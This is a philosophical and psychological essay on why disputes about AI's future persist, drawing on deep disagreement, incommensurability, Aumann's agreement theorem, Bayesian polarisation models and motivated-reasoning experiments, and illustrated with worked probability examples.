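Fogelin calls a disagreement deep when it comes from a clash between background commitments, which normally guide an argument without being its subject. His example is the dispute over affirmative action quotas. Opponents assume that only individuals can have moral claims, while supporters assume that social groups can have claims against other groups. Even if both sides were unbiased and consistent and accepted the same history and statistics, they would still disagree. Stating these assumptions openly does not settle the dispute, because behind each one is "a whole system of mutually supporting propositions". Narayanan and Kapoor's bundle, described forty years later, is a similar idea. Fogelin concluded that deep disagreements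 have no rational resolution, though he did not claim that they are common.

The closest parallel in AI is the dispute over the burden of proof. Narayanan and Kapoor offer their view as a "historically grounded default" against which people can compare more exceptional accounts. By that standard, anyone who predicts a break with history has to supply the evidence for it. Someone who thinks AI could escape human control within a few years will want developers to show first that it is safe, because proof of danger might come too late. Both sides can call themselves conservative, since the word can describe a forecaster who predicts modest change or an engineer who designs for the worst load a structure might have to bear.

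A simple decision rule does not remove the difficulty. Suppose both sides agree to restrict AI whenever pL > C, where p is the probability that the restriction prevents a catastrophe, L is the loss from that catastrophe and C is the cost of the restriction. If L is 1,000 times C, the restriction is worthwhile at any p above 0.1%. But the rule does not specify who has to establish p, or what to assume until someone does. Narayanan and Kapoor distrust such probabilities and think drastic restrictions could do great harm, so they can ask for proof that the restriction is safe, just as their opponents ask for proof that the AI is safe. The two sides have no shared record they can consult to settle the dispute.

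Still, this dispute is probably shallower than Fogelin's examples. Societies place the burden of proof differently for different products. A drug company has to show that a medicine is safe before selling it, whereas for many other goods someone has to show harm afterwards. Both camps can argue about which features of a product justify requiring proof in advance, such as a risk of irreversible harm, and whether AI has them. Both opposed giving AI autonomous control over critical systems in their joint statement, so they seem to place the burden the same way in that case.

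Other philosophers have resisted Fogelin's conclusion. Larry Wright separates the modest claim that argument cannot settle some disputes from the radical claim that nothing rational can. The modest claim is easier to accept in disputes about AI, because someone might change their mind about the burden of proof after seeing how a release or a restriction turned out, even if no argument had persuaded them. Richard Feldman, in *Deep Disagreement, Rational Resolutions, and Critical Thinking* (2005), argues that deep disagreements can be rationally resolved. One possible resolution is for both sides to suspend judgment, though a government deciding whether to license a model cannot put off acting indefinitely.

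Arroyo (2024), in *What are Deep Disagreements?*, finds that Fogelin's article unintentionally contains two models of deep disagreement. In one, whole systems of belief conflict, and in the other, only a few ultimate beliefs do. In a dispute about AI, if a person's belief about who bears the burden of proof is an ultimate belief, two people could understand each other perfectly and still be unable to agree on that point. If it is part of a larger system, a critic who knows only that belief will probably misjudge the reasons for it.

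### Could a worldview be wholly alien?

Fogelin's thesis is about settling disagreements, and people can understand a dispute without being able to settle it. He explains one side of the abortion debate by describing the belief that an immortal soul enters the fertilised egg, then admits that his heart is not really in it and that he does not know how well he is representing the position. This looks like partial understanding by someone committed to a different view. Barris (2018), in *Deep Disagreement and the Virtues of Argumentative and Epistemic Incapacity*, goes much further, arguing that deep disagreement makes each position literally incomprehensible to the other side.

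Davidson gives a reason to doubt that anyone could be in a position to say that a group has a wholly alien way of conceiving the world. We would be unable to translate such a group's language. Yet to count its way of conceiving the world as a conceptual scheme at all, we would have to suppose that most of what the group said was true, and we understand what makes a foreign sentence true only through translation. For example, to say that "Schnee ist weiss" is true if and only if snow is white is already to translate it. So we could never establish that a language was both largely true and wholly untranslatable.

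Davidson then turns to partial failures of translation. Suppose a friend watches a ketch, a kind of two-masted sailing boat, go past and says, "Look at that handsome yawl." He may have mistaken the boat for a yawl, another two-masted kind, but if he has good eyesight and a clear view, he more likely uses the word differently. We can only judge this because we assume that he is right about most other things. Davidson calls this assumption charity and thinks we could not begin to interpret anyone without it. Partial failures make sense against a background of successful translation. Even then, he thinks, no evidence can force us to say that the difference is in someone's concepts and not in their beliefs.

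This rules out reading Narayanan and Kapoor's claim as saying that there is a complete break in meaning between the two sides. Narayanan and Kapoor explained Alexander's misreading by describing in plain English both what they meant and what he seemed to have understood, which they could not have done if the break were complete. The two sides also share a great deal of English and statistics, and they often cite the same studies.

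But charity can cause misreading. Readers who assume that an opponent's claims are mostly right by the readers' own standards tend to read their own meanings into the opponent's words. Some readers took GPT-5's disappointing release as support for the normal-technology view. They probably made this mistake, since they credited Narayanan and Kapoor with a prediction about capabilities that would have been sensible if the readers had made it themselves.

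Kuhn (1990), in *The Road Since Structure*, defends a narrower version of incommensurability, limited to the parts of a language where two communities sort things into different kinds. He holds that two kinds can overlap only if one includes the other, so nothing is both a dog and a cat. In Ptolemy's astronomy, the sun was a planet and the earth was not, and Copernicus reversed this. Adding the Copernican "planet" to Ptolemy's vocabulary would break the rule, because the two kinds share some members and neither includes the other. "Planets travel around the sun" therefore has no exact equivalent in the older vocabulary.

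"Human ability" comes close to being such a case in the AI dispute. When people do better by using AI, Narayanan and Kapoor count the improvement as human ability, because they include what people can do with their tools. Someone who compares unaided people with machines would credit the improvement to AI. The two classifications overlap, and "AI has overtaken human ability" can be true in one and false in the other.

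Kuhn accepts that one can learn a language without being able to translate it; the process, he writes, "produces bilinguals, not translators". A historian who has learned Ptolemy's use of "planet" can follow Ptolemy, but must always remember which community the conversation belongs to. An AI researcher who has learned both uses of "control" must do the same. Kuhn had earlier been more hopeful about translation. According to *Kuhn on Translation* (2024), he described scientists on the two sides of a revolution as recognising that they belong to different language communities and working to become translators. Philosophers disagree about how much he later narrowed his thesis. The encyclopedia describes his later position as a more restricted version of the original, but McDowell (2025) argues that the thesis was local from the start.

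### What would count against the account

If Kuhn's later account is right, a person committed to one view of AI should be able to understand a rival view, though slowly and incompletely. Most of their mistakes should involve words that the two sides use in different senses, and far fewer should involve names or dates. They should understand a whole essay better than a sentence quoted out of context, and do better still if someone first explains the vocabulary. People who once held the rival view should do especially well, because they have already learned its language.

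This account only partly fits the recorded exchanges. The term "human ability" may have contributed to the trouble over forecasting. But Alexander had read the whole essay and still passed over the condition about self-interest when he discussed persuasion, and no special meaning of a term explains that.

There is also evidence that the bundles are looser than Narayanan and Kapoor suggest. They warn against mixing the two worldviews but accept that a reader can coherently take one half of their case without the other. *AI is Not Normal Technology* says their policy conclusions may be correct, though mostly for reasons that depend on AI not being normal. If many people combined parts of the two views without contradiction, it would be hard to argue that each part depends on the others.

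The account also leaves open whether commitment contributes to the misunderstanding, since a newcomer to AI could misread "control" as badly as an opponent does. Comparing committed with uncommitted readers would separate the effect of commitment from that of differences in meaning only if both groups knew the rival vocabulary equally well. If the committed readers still made more mistakes, differences in meaning would not explain the extra ones.

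A writer can use this account to dismiss a fair objection by saying that the critic is reading from inside another worldview. A writer who says this should be able to name the word that misled the critic and rewrite the sentence without it. If the critic understands the new sentence and still thinks it is false, the objection does not come from a misreading.

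## Formal models of people who share evidence and still disagree

Two people can mean the same things by their words, read the same reports and still reach different conclusions. Economists, psychologists and philosophers have built mathematical models of such people to find out how much disagreement would remain if nobody were biased, and the best-known early result seems to imply that none would.

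### Why honest forecasters might have to agree

Aumann (1976) proved in *Agreeing to Disagree* that two people with the same priors must give an event the same probability once their probabilities are common knowledge. People with the same priors would agree about everything if they had the same information. Their probabilities are common knowledge when each person knows both probabilities, knows that the other knows them, and so on without end.

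Suppose two forecasters both start at 50% on whether a company will release a new model this year, and then each hears a piece of private news. The first rises to 80%, or odds of 4:1, and the second falls to 33%, or odds of 1:2. They tell each other only these numbers. The first can infer that the second's news was half as likely if the release will happen as if it won't, so she halves her odds to 2:1. The second multiplies his odds by four and also gets 2:1, so both finish at 67%. This shortcut works only if the two pieces of news are independent, but it shows how one person's probability can summarize everything that person knows.

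Aumann's proof is more general. Let M be what is common knowledge between the two, understood as a set of possible situations. The first person's private information divides M into smaller sets K₁, K₂ and so on. She gives the event A the same probability p in every one of them, because otherwise p would not be common knowledge. Therefore

P(A | M) = Σ P(Kᵢ | M) × P(A | Kᵢ) = Σ P(Kᵢ | M) × p = p.

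The same reasoning shows that P(A | M) also equals the second person's probability, q. People with the same priors assign the same value to P(A | M), so p = q. If their priors differ, they may assign different values, and the proof fails.

AI forecasters plainly lack common knowledge of each other's estimates. Narayanan and Kapoor, for example, did not answer Alexander's request for a date, so any estimate they have cannot be common knowledge. The theorem also covers only probabilities for the same event, and forecasters may mean different systems by "AGI".

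Aumann's result can still apply without the missing number. *Are Disagreements Honest?* (Cowen and Hanson, 2004) reviews later work in which economists relaxed his assumptions. The two people don't need to know each other's exact estimates, as long as both are aware that one estimate is at least as high as the other. Small doubts about whether the other person is sincere allow only small differences between the estimates. Everyone in the AI dispute knows that *AI 2027* gives a rapid transformation a higher probability than Narayanan and Kapoor do, so if both sides had the same priors and meant the same event, their disagreement would still conflict with the theorem.

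That leaves the priors, which probably do differ between the two sides. Narayanan and Kapoor start from the history of earlier general-purpose technologies, while *AI 2027* gives more weight to trends in AI research itself, a difference that reading the same papers would not remove.

### Does persistent disagreement reveal a lack of interest in the truth?

Cowen and Hanson accept that people with different priors can go on disagreeing, but ask whether people would approve of the priors their disagreements require. They cite a survey in which almost half of the sociologists expected to become one of the top ten leaders in their field. People commonly criticise others for such self-flattering beliefs, yet seem to assume, without much evidence, that they themselves reason better than others. That assumption and a few random influences could produce endless disputes. Cowen and Hanson therefore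 call typical disagreements dishonest, meaning that people break a standard they hold others to. They add that academics who accept the theory still disagree, and conclude that most people do not fundamentally seek the truth.

Cowen and Hanson also estimate roughly how many pairs of people should have stopped having self-flattering disagreements. If one person in 10,000 seeks the truth and follows these standards, and two billion people each have 100 long conversations, about 1,000 pairs of such people should have met, recognised each other and stopped. Cowen and Hanson know of no such pairs, except possibly among cults or fans. Hanson had the same problem himself. His long dispute with Yudkowsky, whom he and Cowen had thanked for comments on the paper, began four years after it.

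The argument is weakest where it infers self-flattery from persistent disagreement. Someone may trust historical precedent more than trend lines without thinking herself cleverer than people who do the reverse. Cowen and Hanson doubt that such differences explain much, because people can form independent opinions on far more topics than their DNA could encode. But a few general habits of thought, such as how far they extend a trend line, could produce many disputes about AI. If so, we can infer little about people's motives from the fact that they keep disagreeing.

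They have a better point about where priors come from. A forecaster who thinks she would have held the other camp's prior if she had trained in a different department has some reason to give that prior weight. This might bring the two camps closer, though it does not settle how far either should move. But someone who uses the argument only against opponents will attribute to them a motive they would reject, because he assumes he reasons better than they do.

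### Moving apart without bias

Bayes' rule gives the correct way to change a probability in the light of evidence. For a claim H and evidence D, its odds form is

P(H | D) / P(not H | D) = [P(D | H) / P(D | not H)] × [P(H) / P(not H)].

The last fraction is the person's prior odds. The fraction before it is the likelihood ratio, which compares the two likelihoods. A ratio above 1 raises the odds, and a ratio below 1 lowers them.

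The rule does not require two people to have the same likelihood ratio. In *Belief polarization is not always irrational*, Jern, Chang and Kemp (2014) imagine that Smith and Jones have left a chess game unfinished. Alice and Bob look at the board and agree that white is ahead. Alice thinks Smith is playing white, so she concludes that Smith is the stronger player. Bob thinks Smith is playing black, so he concludes that Jones is.

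Belief polarisation, in which two people move further apart after seeing the same evidence, can be rational, though many psychologists had treated it as a sure sign of irrationality. Jern and colleagues worked out when it can be. They assumed that the two people agree on how the variables are related and differ only in their starting probabilities. If the evidence depends only on the claim, both people must move in the same direction. They can move in opposite directions only if some background factor also affects the evidence other than through the claim. In the chess game, that factor is who has the white pieces. When Jern and colleagues filled in models of this kind with random probabilities, 20,000 times for each version, between about 5% and 12% of the simulated pairs diverged.

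An invented example shows how this could happen with AI. Two observers each give 50% to the claim that AI will transform the economy within ten years. A report then shows that AI systems' test scores have jumped while firms' use of AI has barely risen. What the report means depends on whether capability drives economic impact or adoption sets the pace. The observers agree on how probable such a report would be in each case:

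| Background assumption | Claim true | Claim false |
|---|---|---|
| Capability drives impact | 0.6 | 0.2 |
| Adoption sets the pace | 0.1 | 0.4 |

People who think capability drives impact would expect scores to jump shortly before a transformation, and would expect firms to catch up. Those who think adoption sets the pace would expect use to stay flat if no transformation were near.

The first observer is 90% sure that capability drives impact and thinks this is independent of whether the claim is true. For this observer, the probability of the report is

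- if the claim is true, 0.9 × 0.6 + 0.1 × 0.1 = 0.55
- if the claim is false, 0.9 × 0.2 + 0.1 × 0.4 = 0.22

The likelihood ratio is 0.55/0.22 = 2.5. Starting from even odds, the first observer ends at 2.5:1, or about 71%.

The second observer is only 10% sure that capability drives impact, so the probabilities are

- if the claim is true, 0.1 × 0.6 + 0.9 × 0.1 = 0.15
- if the claim is false, 0.1 × 0.2 + 0.9 × 0.4 = 0.38

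The ratio is about 0.39, and the second observer's confidence in the claim falls to about 28%. The two observers agreed exactly about the claim before reading the report and are now 43 percentage points apart, though neither has made a mistake. Someone who began about 43% sure that capability drives impact would have learned nothing about the claim from the report.

The report also makes both observers more confident in the background assumption that capability drives impact. The first observer's probability rises from 90% to about 94%, and the second's from 10% to about 15%. So the second observer moves slightly towards the first one's view of how the economy works, but sharply away from the first one's conclusion.

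### Why the other person looks biased

Neither observer has stated what they think drives economic impact. The first sees a report that favours the claim by 2.5 to 1, then sees the second become less confident. To anyone who takes the first observer's background assumption for granted, this looks like a refusal to accept evidence. The second observer has the same impression of the first.

Bayes' rule can even support the suspicion. Suppose the first observer initially gives a 10% chance that the second is biased against the claim, and a 90% chance that the second is honest and shares the first one's assumptions. Suppose also that a biased person would become less confident in 90% of such cases and an honest one in 5%. After seeing the second observer's confidence drop, the first should be about 67% sure that the second is biased. This calculation goes wrong because it leaves out the possibility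 that the second is honest but starts from a different assumption. Suppose the first had given that possibility a 30% chance, leaving 60% for an honest person with the same assumptions, and that honest people with the different assumption also become less confident 90% of the time. The probability of bias then rises only to 23%, and the different assumption is the most likely explanation, at 69%.

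As a result, a person can state an opponent's conclusion correctly but misstate the reasons for it. This may partly explain why, as Narayanan and Kapoor remarked, both sides seem to grow more certain as evidence about adoption accumulates.

The observers could find the source of their disagreement by asking each other what probability they would give under each background assumption. If both suppose that capability drives impact, the table gives odds of 3:1, so both would say 75%. If both suppose that adoption sets the pace, both would say 20%. They disagree only about which assumption is true, which makes it a crux. Real forecasters are unlikely to agree so closely on the table, though some studies of opposing forecasters have tried to measure how much a given crux would change their minds.

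### Do people reason this way?

Jern and colleagues tested their account on 417 people recruited online, using invented diseases to keep out emotion and outside knowledge. A patient has one of four diseases, two in each of two classes, and a test usually identifies the right disease but sometimes names a wrong one. In the illustration that accompanies the experiment, a doctor starts with probabilities of 5% and 30% for the diseases in the first class, and 25% and 40% for those in the second, so the second class starts at 65%. One test then points to the 5% disease and another to the 40% disease. Both can't be right, so the doctor has good reason to think the first is probably wrong. If a test is right 70% of the time and produces each wrong answer 10% of the time, the doctor's probability for the second class rises to about 82%. The same results make a colleague with the opposite starting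 probabilities more confident in the first class by the same amount.

Participants saw a chart of how common each disease was, judged which class the disease belonged to, saw two conflicting test results and judged again. Some also had to choose which test was more likely to be accurate. Among these, 43% became more certain when Bayes' rule favoured greater certainty, compared with 22% in a control group whose results should not have changed their certainty. When the rule favoured less certainty, 63% became less certain, compared with 39% of the control group. But many people changed their certainty in the wrong direction or not at all. Among participants who were not asked about accuracy, the most common response was to become less certain, even when the rule favoured more certainty. Jern and colleagues claim only "qualified support". The experiment shows that some people take background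 probabilities into account in an unemotional task, but it did not test whether people do so when their reputation depends on a forecast.

The disease example also shows the difference between reasonable doubt and bias. A doctor who discounts the unlikely test result ends up 82% confident in the favoured class, while one who ignores it ends up about 90% confident, which is too high because the result was still some evidence against that class. Forecasters may be right to call an inconvenient benchmark or survey flawed, but they should still be a little less confident than if they had never seen it.

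### When more data does not help

In the invented example, enough further reports would bring the two observers back toward agreement. Suppose the same kind of report comes out every quarter, with each result independent of the others given the claim and the background assumption. The second observer's confidence in the claim falls to 23% after two reports, then starts to rise and reaches about 86% after ten. By then the first observer's is above 99%. A long run of such reports is much more probable in the 0.6 case than in any other, so both observers learn from it what drives impact as well as whether the claim is true.

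That recovery depends on both observers being certain of the numbers in the table. In *Fragility of asymptotic agreement under Bayesian learning*, Acemoglu, Chernozhukov and Yildiz (2016) found that, for some forms of uncertainty about how the evidence relates to the truth, even a vanishingly small amount leaves people in substantial disagreement after infinitely many observations.

In their simplest case, shown here with invented percentages, two people watch an endless public series of signals to learn whether A or B is true. The first is almost sure that 70% of the signals will match the truth, and the second is almost sure that 75% will. Each allows a narrow margin around that figure and gives a tiny probability to the signals being uninformative, in which case any percentage could turn up. In the long run, 70% of the signals point to A. The first person becomes nearly certain of A. The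 second did not expect 70% under either A or B, so they conclude that the signals are uninformative and return to their starting probability. If 75% of the signals had pointed to A, the second person would have become nearly certain of A and the first would have returned to their starting probability. If they started at one-third and two-thirds, they end at least a third apart. Before the first signal arrives, each person is almost certain of learning the truth and almost certain that the other will not.

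People can reasonably lose faith in a signal that does not behave as they expected. Acemoglu and colleagues give the example of inspectors looking for a secret nuclear weapons programme. Radioactive residue at three sites would be strong evidence of one, but residue everywhere in the country would suggest that the instruments were faulty. Similarly, if AI systems scored very high on every benchmark, one forecaster might see rapid progress and another might conclude that the benchmarks measure very little.

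The two people in this model come to agree about what future signals will look like but still disagree about what the signals mean, as the two teams do about benchmarks. There is still reason to collect data, because the result depends on the exact form of people's doubts. In one standard version of the model, lasting disagreement arises if the probability they give to surprising frequencies falls slowly, but not if it falls as fast as in a normal distribution. Even when beliefs eventually diverge, they can stay close for a long time first.

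### Drifting in a direction one could have predicted

In all the models so far, people cannot expect their own confidence to rise or fall on average. Before the invented report came out, the first observer knew that it might raise their confidence in the claim to 71%, and that any other report would lower it to about 37%. Weighted by their probabilities, these average exactly 50%, which is where the observer started. Bayes' rule always has this consequence when people know what they have observed and how to respond to it, because anyone who expects to be more confident tomorrow should already be more confident today.

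Yet people often can predict how their views will change. *Rational Polarization* (Dorst, 2023) gives the example of the philosopher G. A. Cohen, who had to choose between Harvard and Oxford in 1961. Most students at Oxford accepted a philosophical distinction that most at Harvard rejected. Cohen could therefore predict his later opinion from his choice of university, even though that choice was no evidence for or against the distinction. A young researcher choosing between a laboratory that worries about superintelligence and a department that studies how technologies spread may be in a similar position.

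Dorst argues that people's opinions can rationally drift in a predictable direction if the evidence is ambiguous, meaning that they should be unsure how to respond to it. Such drift is usually explained as conformity to the people around them. His example is a word puzzle with missing letters, where a fair coin toss determines whether any word fits. Someone who finds a word becomes certain that one fits. Someone who finds nothing may have missed a word, so Dorst argues that they should lower their confidence only a little. On average, then, a person's confidence that a word fits rises slightly. Working on each puzzle is likely to make them more accurate, but they can predict that after many puzzles they will overestimate how many have solutions.

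Dorst thinks reading arguments is similar. He told MIT News, in *How do reasonable people disagree?*, that finding a flaw in a study gives clear evidence against it, while a reader who finds none may not know what to make of it. He added that people's existing beliefs can make it easier to spot flaws in arguments against their own side. If he is right, careful readers in each AI camp could collect real flaws in the other camp's work and come to know its weaknesses much better than its strengths.

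The main objection is that someone who finds no word has still learned something definite. *Contra Kevin Dorst's Rational Polarization*, a LessWrong post, defends the standard Bayesian approach, in which people update on the answer to the most detailed question they can always answer. Suppose people find the word in half of the puzzles that have one. Finding nothing should then lower their probability that there is a word from 50% to one-third. A quarter of all attempts end at 100% and three-quarters end at one-third, which averages 50%, so the drift disappears. If people instead stopped at 45% after each failure, the average would be about 59%, and the difference from 50% would be an error.

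Dorst's answer depends on the claim that a rational person can't always be sure what their evidence supports. Letters can look as if they ought to form a word, and it may be unclear how strongly that impression counts as evidence that they do. The objection seems stronger for puzzles to the extent that people can record how often they miss a word. Nobody has a comparable record of how often they miss flaws in arguments about superintelligence, so Dorst's account is more plausible there. But a forecaster who has noticed the drift in her own opinions should probably correct for it, at least roughly.

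### What bias would look like

Bullock, in *Partisan Bias and the Bayesian Ideal in the Study of Public Opinion* (2009), concludes that disagreement among partisans is never clear evidence of bias. The models partly support him, because they show that unbiased people can disagree, and even move apart, after seeing the same evidence. They do not show that the people who disagree in real disputes are unbiased. Jern and colleagues built models that could explain several earlier polarisation experiments, including the best-known one, on the death penalty. They claimed only that nobody could rule these explanations out, and denied that people are always or even mostly rational.

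This kind of explanation is easy to construct afterwards, because almost any single change of mind looks reasonable under some background assumption. It is more convincing if researchers measure people's assumptions. Cook and Lewandowsky's *Rational Irrationality* (2016) partly does this by fitting such models to experimental data on beliefs about climate change. For AI, forecasters would ideally record what they think drives economic impact before the next report on adoption comes out.

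They could also record what they would conclude from each possible result. Under Bayes' rule, no background assumption can justify becoming more confident whatever the result. A forecaster who takes both rising and flat adoption as signs that transformation is near would be breaking the rule, as would one who takes both as signs that it is far off. A forecaster who avoids this mistake could still have started out 90% sure that capability drives impact because she liked what it implied. Checking her updates against Bayes' rule would not reveal this, because the rule only covers how she updates from her starting probability.

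## Experiments on motivated reasoning

Motivated reasoning is reasoning guided by the conclusion a person wants to reach, and not only by accuracy. For example, a forecaster might be sure of an assumption because she likes what it implies. Psychologists have tried to detect motivated reasoning in experiments for decades, mostly with students and members of the public, and hardly ever with questions about AI.

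### How a wish could distort an opponent's case

Kunda (1990), in *The Case for Motivated Reasoning*, argued that people try to construct a justification for the conclusion they want that would persuade a neutral observer, and accept the conclusion only if they succeed. What they want to conclude affects which memories and rules they use in the justification. They do not notice this, so they feel objective.

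In one experiment that Kunda reviewed, researchers led some people to think introversion desirable and others to think extraversion desirable, then asked them for memories of their own behaviour. The first group recalled more times when they had acted like introverts. In a second study, such memories also came faster to people led to value introversion. Someone who hopes AI will turn out to be a normal technology might search memory in the same way when asked why anybody expects superintelligence soon, and recall a wild prediction from social media before the argument about automated research. Someone who has staked a career on rapid change may remember a sceptic who said language models would never write working programs, and attribute that opinion to Narayanan and Kapoor. Both are recalling something a real opponent said, so neither feels they are making anything up.

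People may also apply different standards of proof depending on which conclusion they want. Kunda describes a puzzle in which a witness says that the car in a hit-and-run accident was green. Such witnesses are right 80% of the time, and only 15% of the cars in town are green. The chance that the car was green is 0.12/(0.12 + 0.17), or about 41%, but people typically ignore how rare green cars are. They took this into account when researchers asked them to answer as the lawyer for the green car company. Kunda admitted that the "lawyers" might simply have thought harder.

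A reader with a double standard can end up misstating the opponent's claim. Someone who accepts a historical analogy from their own side, but demands a tested model from *AI 2027*, may describe the scenario as a claim to know the date. The reverse can also happen. *AI is Not Normal Technology* argues that reasoning from the continuity of past technologies, "taken to its limit", implies that no change can be greater than earlier ones. A hurried reader might conclude that Narayanan and Kapoor believe this, although they accept that their thesis could be wrong.

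Kunda credits the psychologist Arie Kruglanski and his colleagues with the idea that what people want to believe also affects when they stop looking for evidence. Edwards and Smith (1996), in *A Disconfirmation Bias in the Evaluation of Arguments*, found that people spend longer on arguments that conflict with their beliefs and try harder to refute them. Once they have an objection, they may stop reading before they reach the sentence that answers it. Some of the mistakes that Alexander made about Narayanan and Kapoor's passages, and that they made about his, would fit this pattern, though a tired reader with no stake in the matter could have made them too.

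Plausibility limits motivated reasoning. In another of the studies Kunda reviewed, extraverts and introverts both described themselves as more extraverted when researchers had led them to think extraversion was useful, but the extraverts still rated themselves well above the introverts. By the same reasoning, a motivated reader should rarely invent a claim that anyone can check against the text, and should misread mostly where the text is vague. People are more likely to rate themselves above average on vague traits than on precise ones, and they do so less when researchers define the trait for them. The words "control" and "normal" are vague enough to leave room for motivated misreading.

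Wanting to reject a view may even help a reader learn the arguments for it. Researchers told some people that they had done badly on an intelligence test and others that they had done well, then gave them a report with points for and against such tests. Those told they had done badly thought the tests less valid, yet they remembered more of the arguments in favour, perhaps because they had tried to refute them. People can therefore reject a case unfairly and still remember it well. The classic experiments measured how people judged evidence. Participants did not have to state an opponent's case and have opponents check it, so the results are only indirect evidence about misreading.

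### The death penalty studies

Lord, Ross and Lepper (1979) ran the best-known experiment, reported in *Biased Assimilation and Attitude Polarization*. They suspected that people on opposing sides would move further apart after seeing the same mixed evidence. Guess and Coppock (2018) later repeated the experiment in *Does Counter-Attitudinal Information Cause Backlash?*, and their appendix describes how it worked.

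Lord and colleagues chose 48 of 151 students for their firm and consistent views on capital punishment. Half were for it and half against. Each student read about two invented studies, one suggesting that the death penalty deters crime and the other that it does not. One study compared states, and the other compared crime rates before and after a change in the law. The researchers varied which method went with which result. For each study, students first saw only the result and rated how far it had changed their views. They then read about the method and criticisms of it, and rated the study's quality and, again, how far their views had changed.

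Supporters of the death penalty rated the quality of the study that favoured deterrence at 1.5, on a scale from −8 to 8, and the other study at −1.6. Opponents rated them at −2.1 and −0.3. By the end, supporters said they had moved 1.5 points further in favour of the death penalty, and opponents said they had moved 1.7 points further against it.

Less famously, the same tables, which Guess and Coppock reprint, show that both groups shifted their views towards a study's result when they had seen only the result. Supporters shifted 0.7 points against the death penalty after the unwelcome result, and opponents shifted 0.4 points in favour after theirs. Most of the divergence came after they read the criticisms. Kunda concluded that people will believe unwelcome evidence if they cannot refute it. But the researchers supplied the criticisms, so the experiment did not show whether students would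 have thought of different objections to each study by themselves.

Later researchers confirmed the biased ratings more readily than the polarisation. In four follow-up studies, Miller, McHoskey and colleagues (1993) found substantial bias in how people judged essays on two controversial issues. They found polarisation on capital punishment when people reported how much their own attitudes had changed. Kuhn and Lao (1996), in *Effects of Evidence on Attitudes*, counted a move from a moderate to an extreme position as genuine polarisation, but not a move from neutral to one side. They found that genuine polarisation occurred, but infrequently.

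In 2014 Guess and Coppock repeated the original procedure with 118 people online. Supporters and opponents again preferred the study that agreed with them, and reported moving even further apart than the students had. Guess and Coppock accepted that the result replicates but disputed its meaning, because everyone in the original experiment had seen one study for each side, with no comparison group shown something else.

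Guess and Coppock made that comparison in a larger experiment, which had 686 participants according to *Errata*, a later list of corrections. They randomly gave each person two reports, which could favour deterrence, oppose it or be inconclusive, and compared people who had started with the same view but read different reports. Among both supporters and opponents of the death penalty, reading two favourable reports instead of two opposing ones raised belief in deterrence by about one point on a seven-point scale. It also raised support for the death penalty itself, by about 0.7 points among supporters and 0.2 among opponents.

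People who report that mixed evidence has strengthened their opinion may therefore be wrong about how it affected them. When they are asked how an article changed their view, they may partly be saying which side they are on. Anyone who relies on what the two AI camps say about themselves could likewise overestimate how far the evidence has pushed them apart.

Guess and Coppock also tested evidence about gun control and arguments about the minimum wage. Of their 24 main estimates, 23 were in the direction of the information, though only 11 were statistically significant at the 5% level. These are averages, so a few people could still have moved the other way. People may also react differently to a dry summary of research than to an opponent arguing with them, and many people meet the rival view of AI through such an opponent.

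### Does skill at reasoning make it worse?

*Motivated Skepticism in the Evaluation of Political Beliefs* (Taber and Lodge, 2006) describes two experiments on affirmative action and gun control. Participants rated arguments for their own side as stronger, accepted them uncritically and argued against opposing ones. Taber and Lodge also report that attitudes became more extreme, especially among people with the firmest views and the most political sophistication. If that applied to AI, specialists would be more prone to this than casual readers.

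Guess and Coppock's gun-control experiment gives some reason to doubt the polarisation, though it was not a replication. They surveyed a nationally representative sample of 2,122 Americans shortly after the 2016 mass shooting in Orlando, when feelings about guns were strong. Evidence for or against gun control did not drive supporters and opponents further apart. They also looked separately at people with extreme attitudes and found no group whose views moved against the evidence.

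Dan Kahan and colleagues found a more specific reason to worry about skilled reasoners in *Motivated Numeracy and Enlightened Self-Government*, which they first circulated in 2013. They gave 1,111 Americans a table of invented results and asked what it showed. In one version, the table was about a skin cream:

| | Rash got better | Rash got worse |
|---|---|---|
| Used the cream | 223 | 75 |
| Did not use the cream | 107 | 21 |

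A smaller share of the cream's users improved (223 of 298, or about 75%) than of the others (107 of 128, or about 84%). At a glance, the cream seems to work because the largest number is in the top left. Another version used the same numbers as counts of cities, grouped by whether they had banned people from carrying concealed handguns and whether crime had gone down or up. The researchers reversed the labels for some participants, so that the correct answer sometimes favoured the ban and sometimes did not.

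People who were good with numbers did better on the skin cream problem. On the gun problem, people were more likely to find the correct answer when it suited their politics, and this gap was largest among those who were best with numbers. Kahan and colleagues proposed that skilled people accepted a quick answer if they liked it and did the calculation if they didn't. Kunda similarly suggested that what people want to believe affects which rules they apply and when they stop reasoning.

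The effect of numerical skill has not held up well. Stagnaro, Tappin and Rand tested it in 2023 and found none (*No association between numerical ability and politically motivated reasoning in a large US probability sample*). So there is little reason to assume that AI experts deceive themselves more or less than other people do.

Kahan thinks the motive is often loyalty to a group. In a passage quoted in Bet On It's *Kahan and the Politically Motivated Reasoning Paradigm*, he points out that people's beliefs about nuclear waste, the HPV vaccine and the death penalty tend to go together, though the evidence on each is completely separate. He takes this as a sign that the beliefs have come to signal group membership. The argument is weaker for AI, where beliefs that go together often support one another. Someone who expects AI to automate research soon has reason to expect superintelligence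 sooner and to worry more about alignment. A belief with no such connection to the rest, such as one about the character of a particular company's chief executive, would be a better sign of loyalty.

### Wanting a conclusion or expecting it

Tappin, Pennycook and Rand raised a more basic objection in *Thinking clearly about causal inferences of politically motivated reasoning* (2020). People who want a conclusion to be true usually already believe it. When researchers show a supporter of gun control a result that favours gun control, the result suits both her politics and her expectations. If she rates it highly, the researchers cannot tell which was responsible, even though they chose the result at random.

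A reader who had no preference about the answer would show the same pattern. Suppose she is 80% sure that the death penalty deters crime, and thinks that a study of it is equally likely to be sound or worthless. A sound study is right 90% of the time, and a worthless one is right half the time. The probability that a sound study reports deterrence is 0.8 × 0.9 + 0.2 × 0.1 = 0.74, compared with 0.5 for a worthless one, so if the study reports deterrence, she should be 60% sure that it is sound. The probability that a sound study reports no deterrence is 0.26, again compared with 0.5, so if the study reports that, she should be only 34% sure. She would rate identical methods differently because of the result, much as the students did in 1979.

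In 1990, Kunda argued that different prior beliefs could explain the results of Lord, Ross and Lepper, and of many other studies of how people judge research. She also described experiments that avoid this problem because the researchers assigned motives at random. In one, students watched a man get a perfect score in a history quiz. Some expected to be his partner in a later game, and others expected to play against him. The future partners judged him to be better at history than the future opponents did. The future opponents thought that luck mattered more in the quiz and that the average student was better at it. Because the groups were random, different prior beliefs cannot explain the result. Even the future opponents rated him above average, so the motive had only a limited effect on their judgment.

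In a study by Kunda, women read an article claiming that caffeine was dangerous for women, and those who drank a lot of it were less convinced than those who drank little. Men who drank a lot showed no such doubt, though they had presumably heard the same things about caffeine, which suggests that the women weren't doubtful simply because they had always thought caffeine safe. The difference among women also appeared only when the article described a serious risk.

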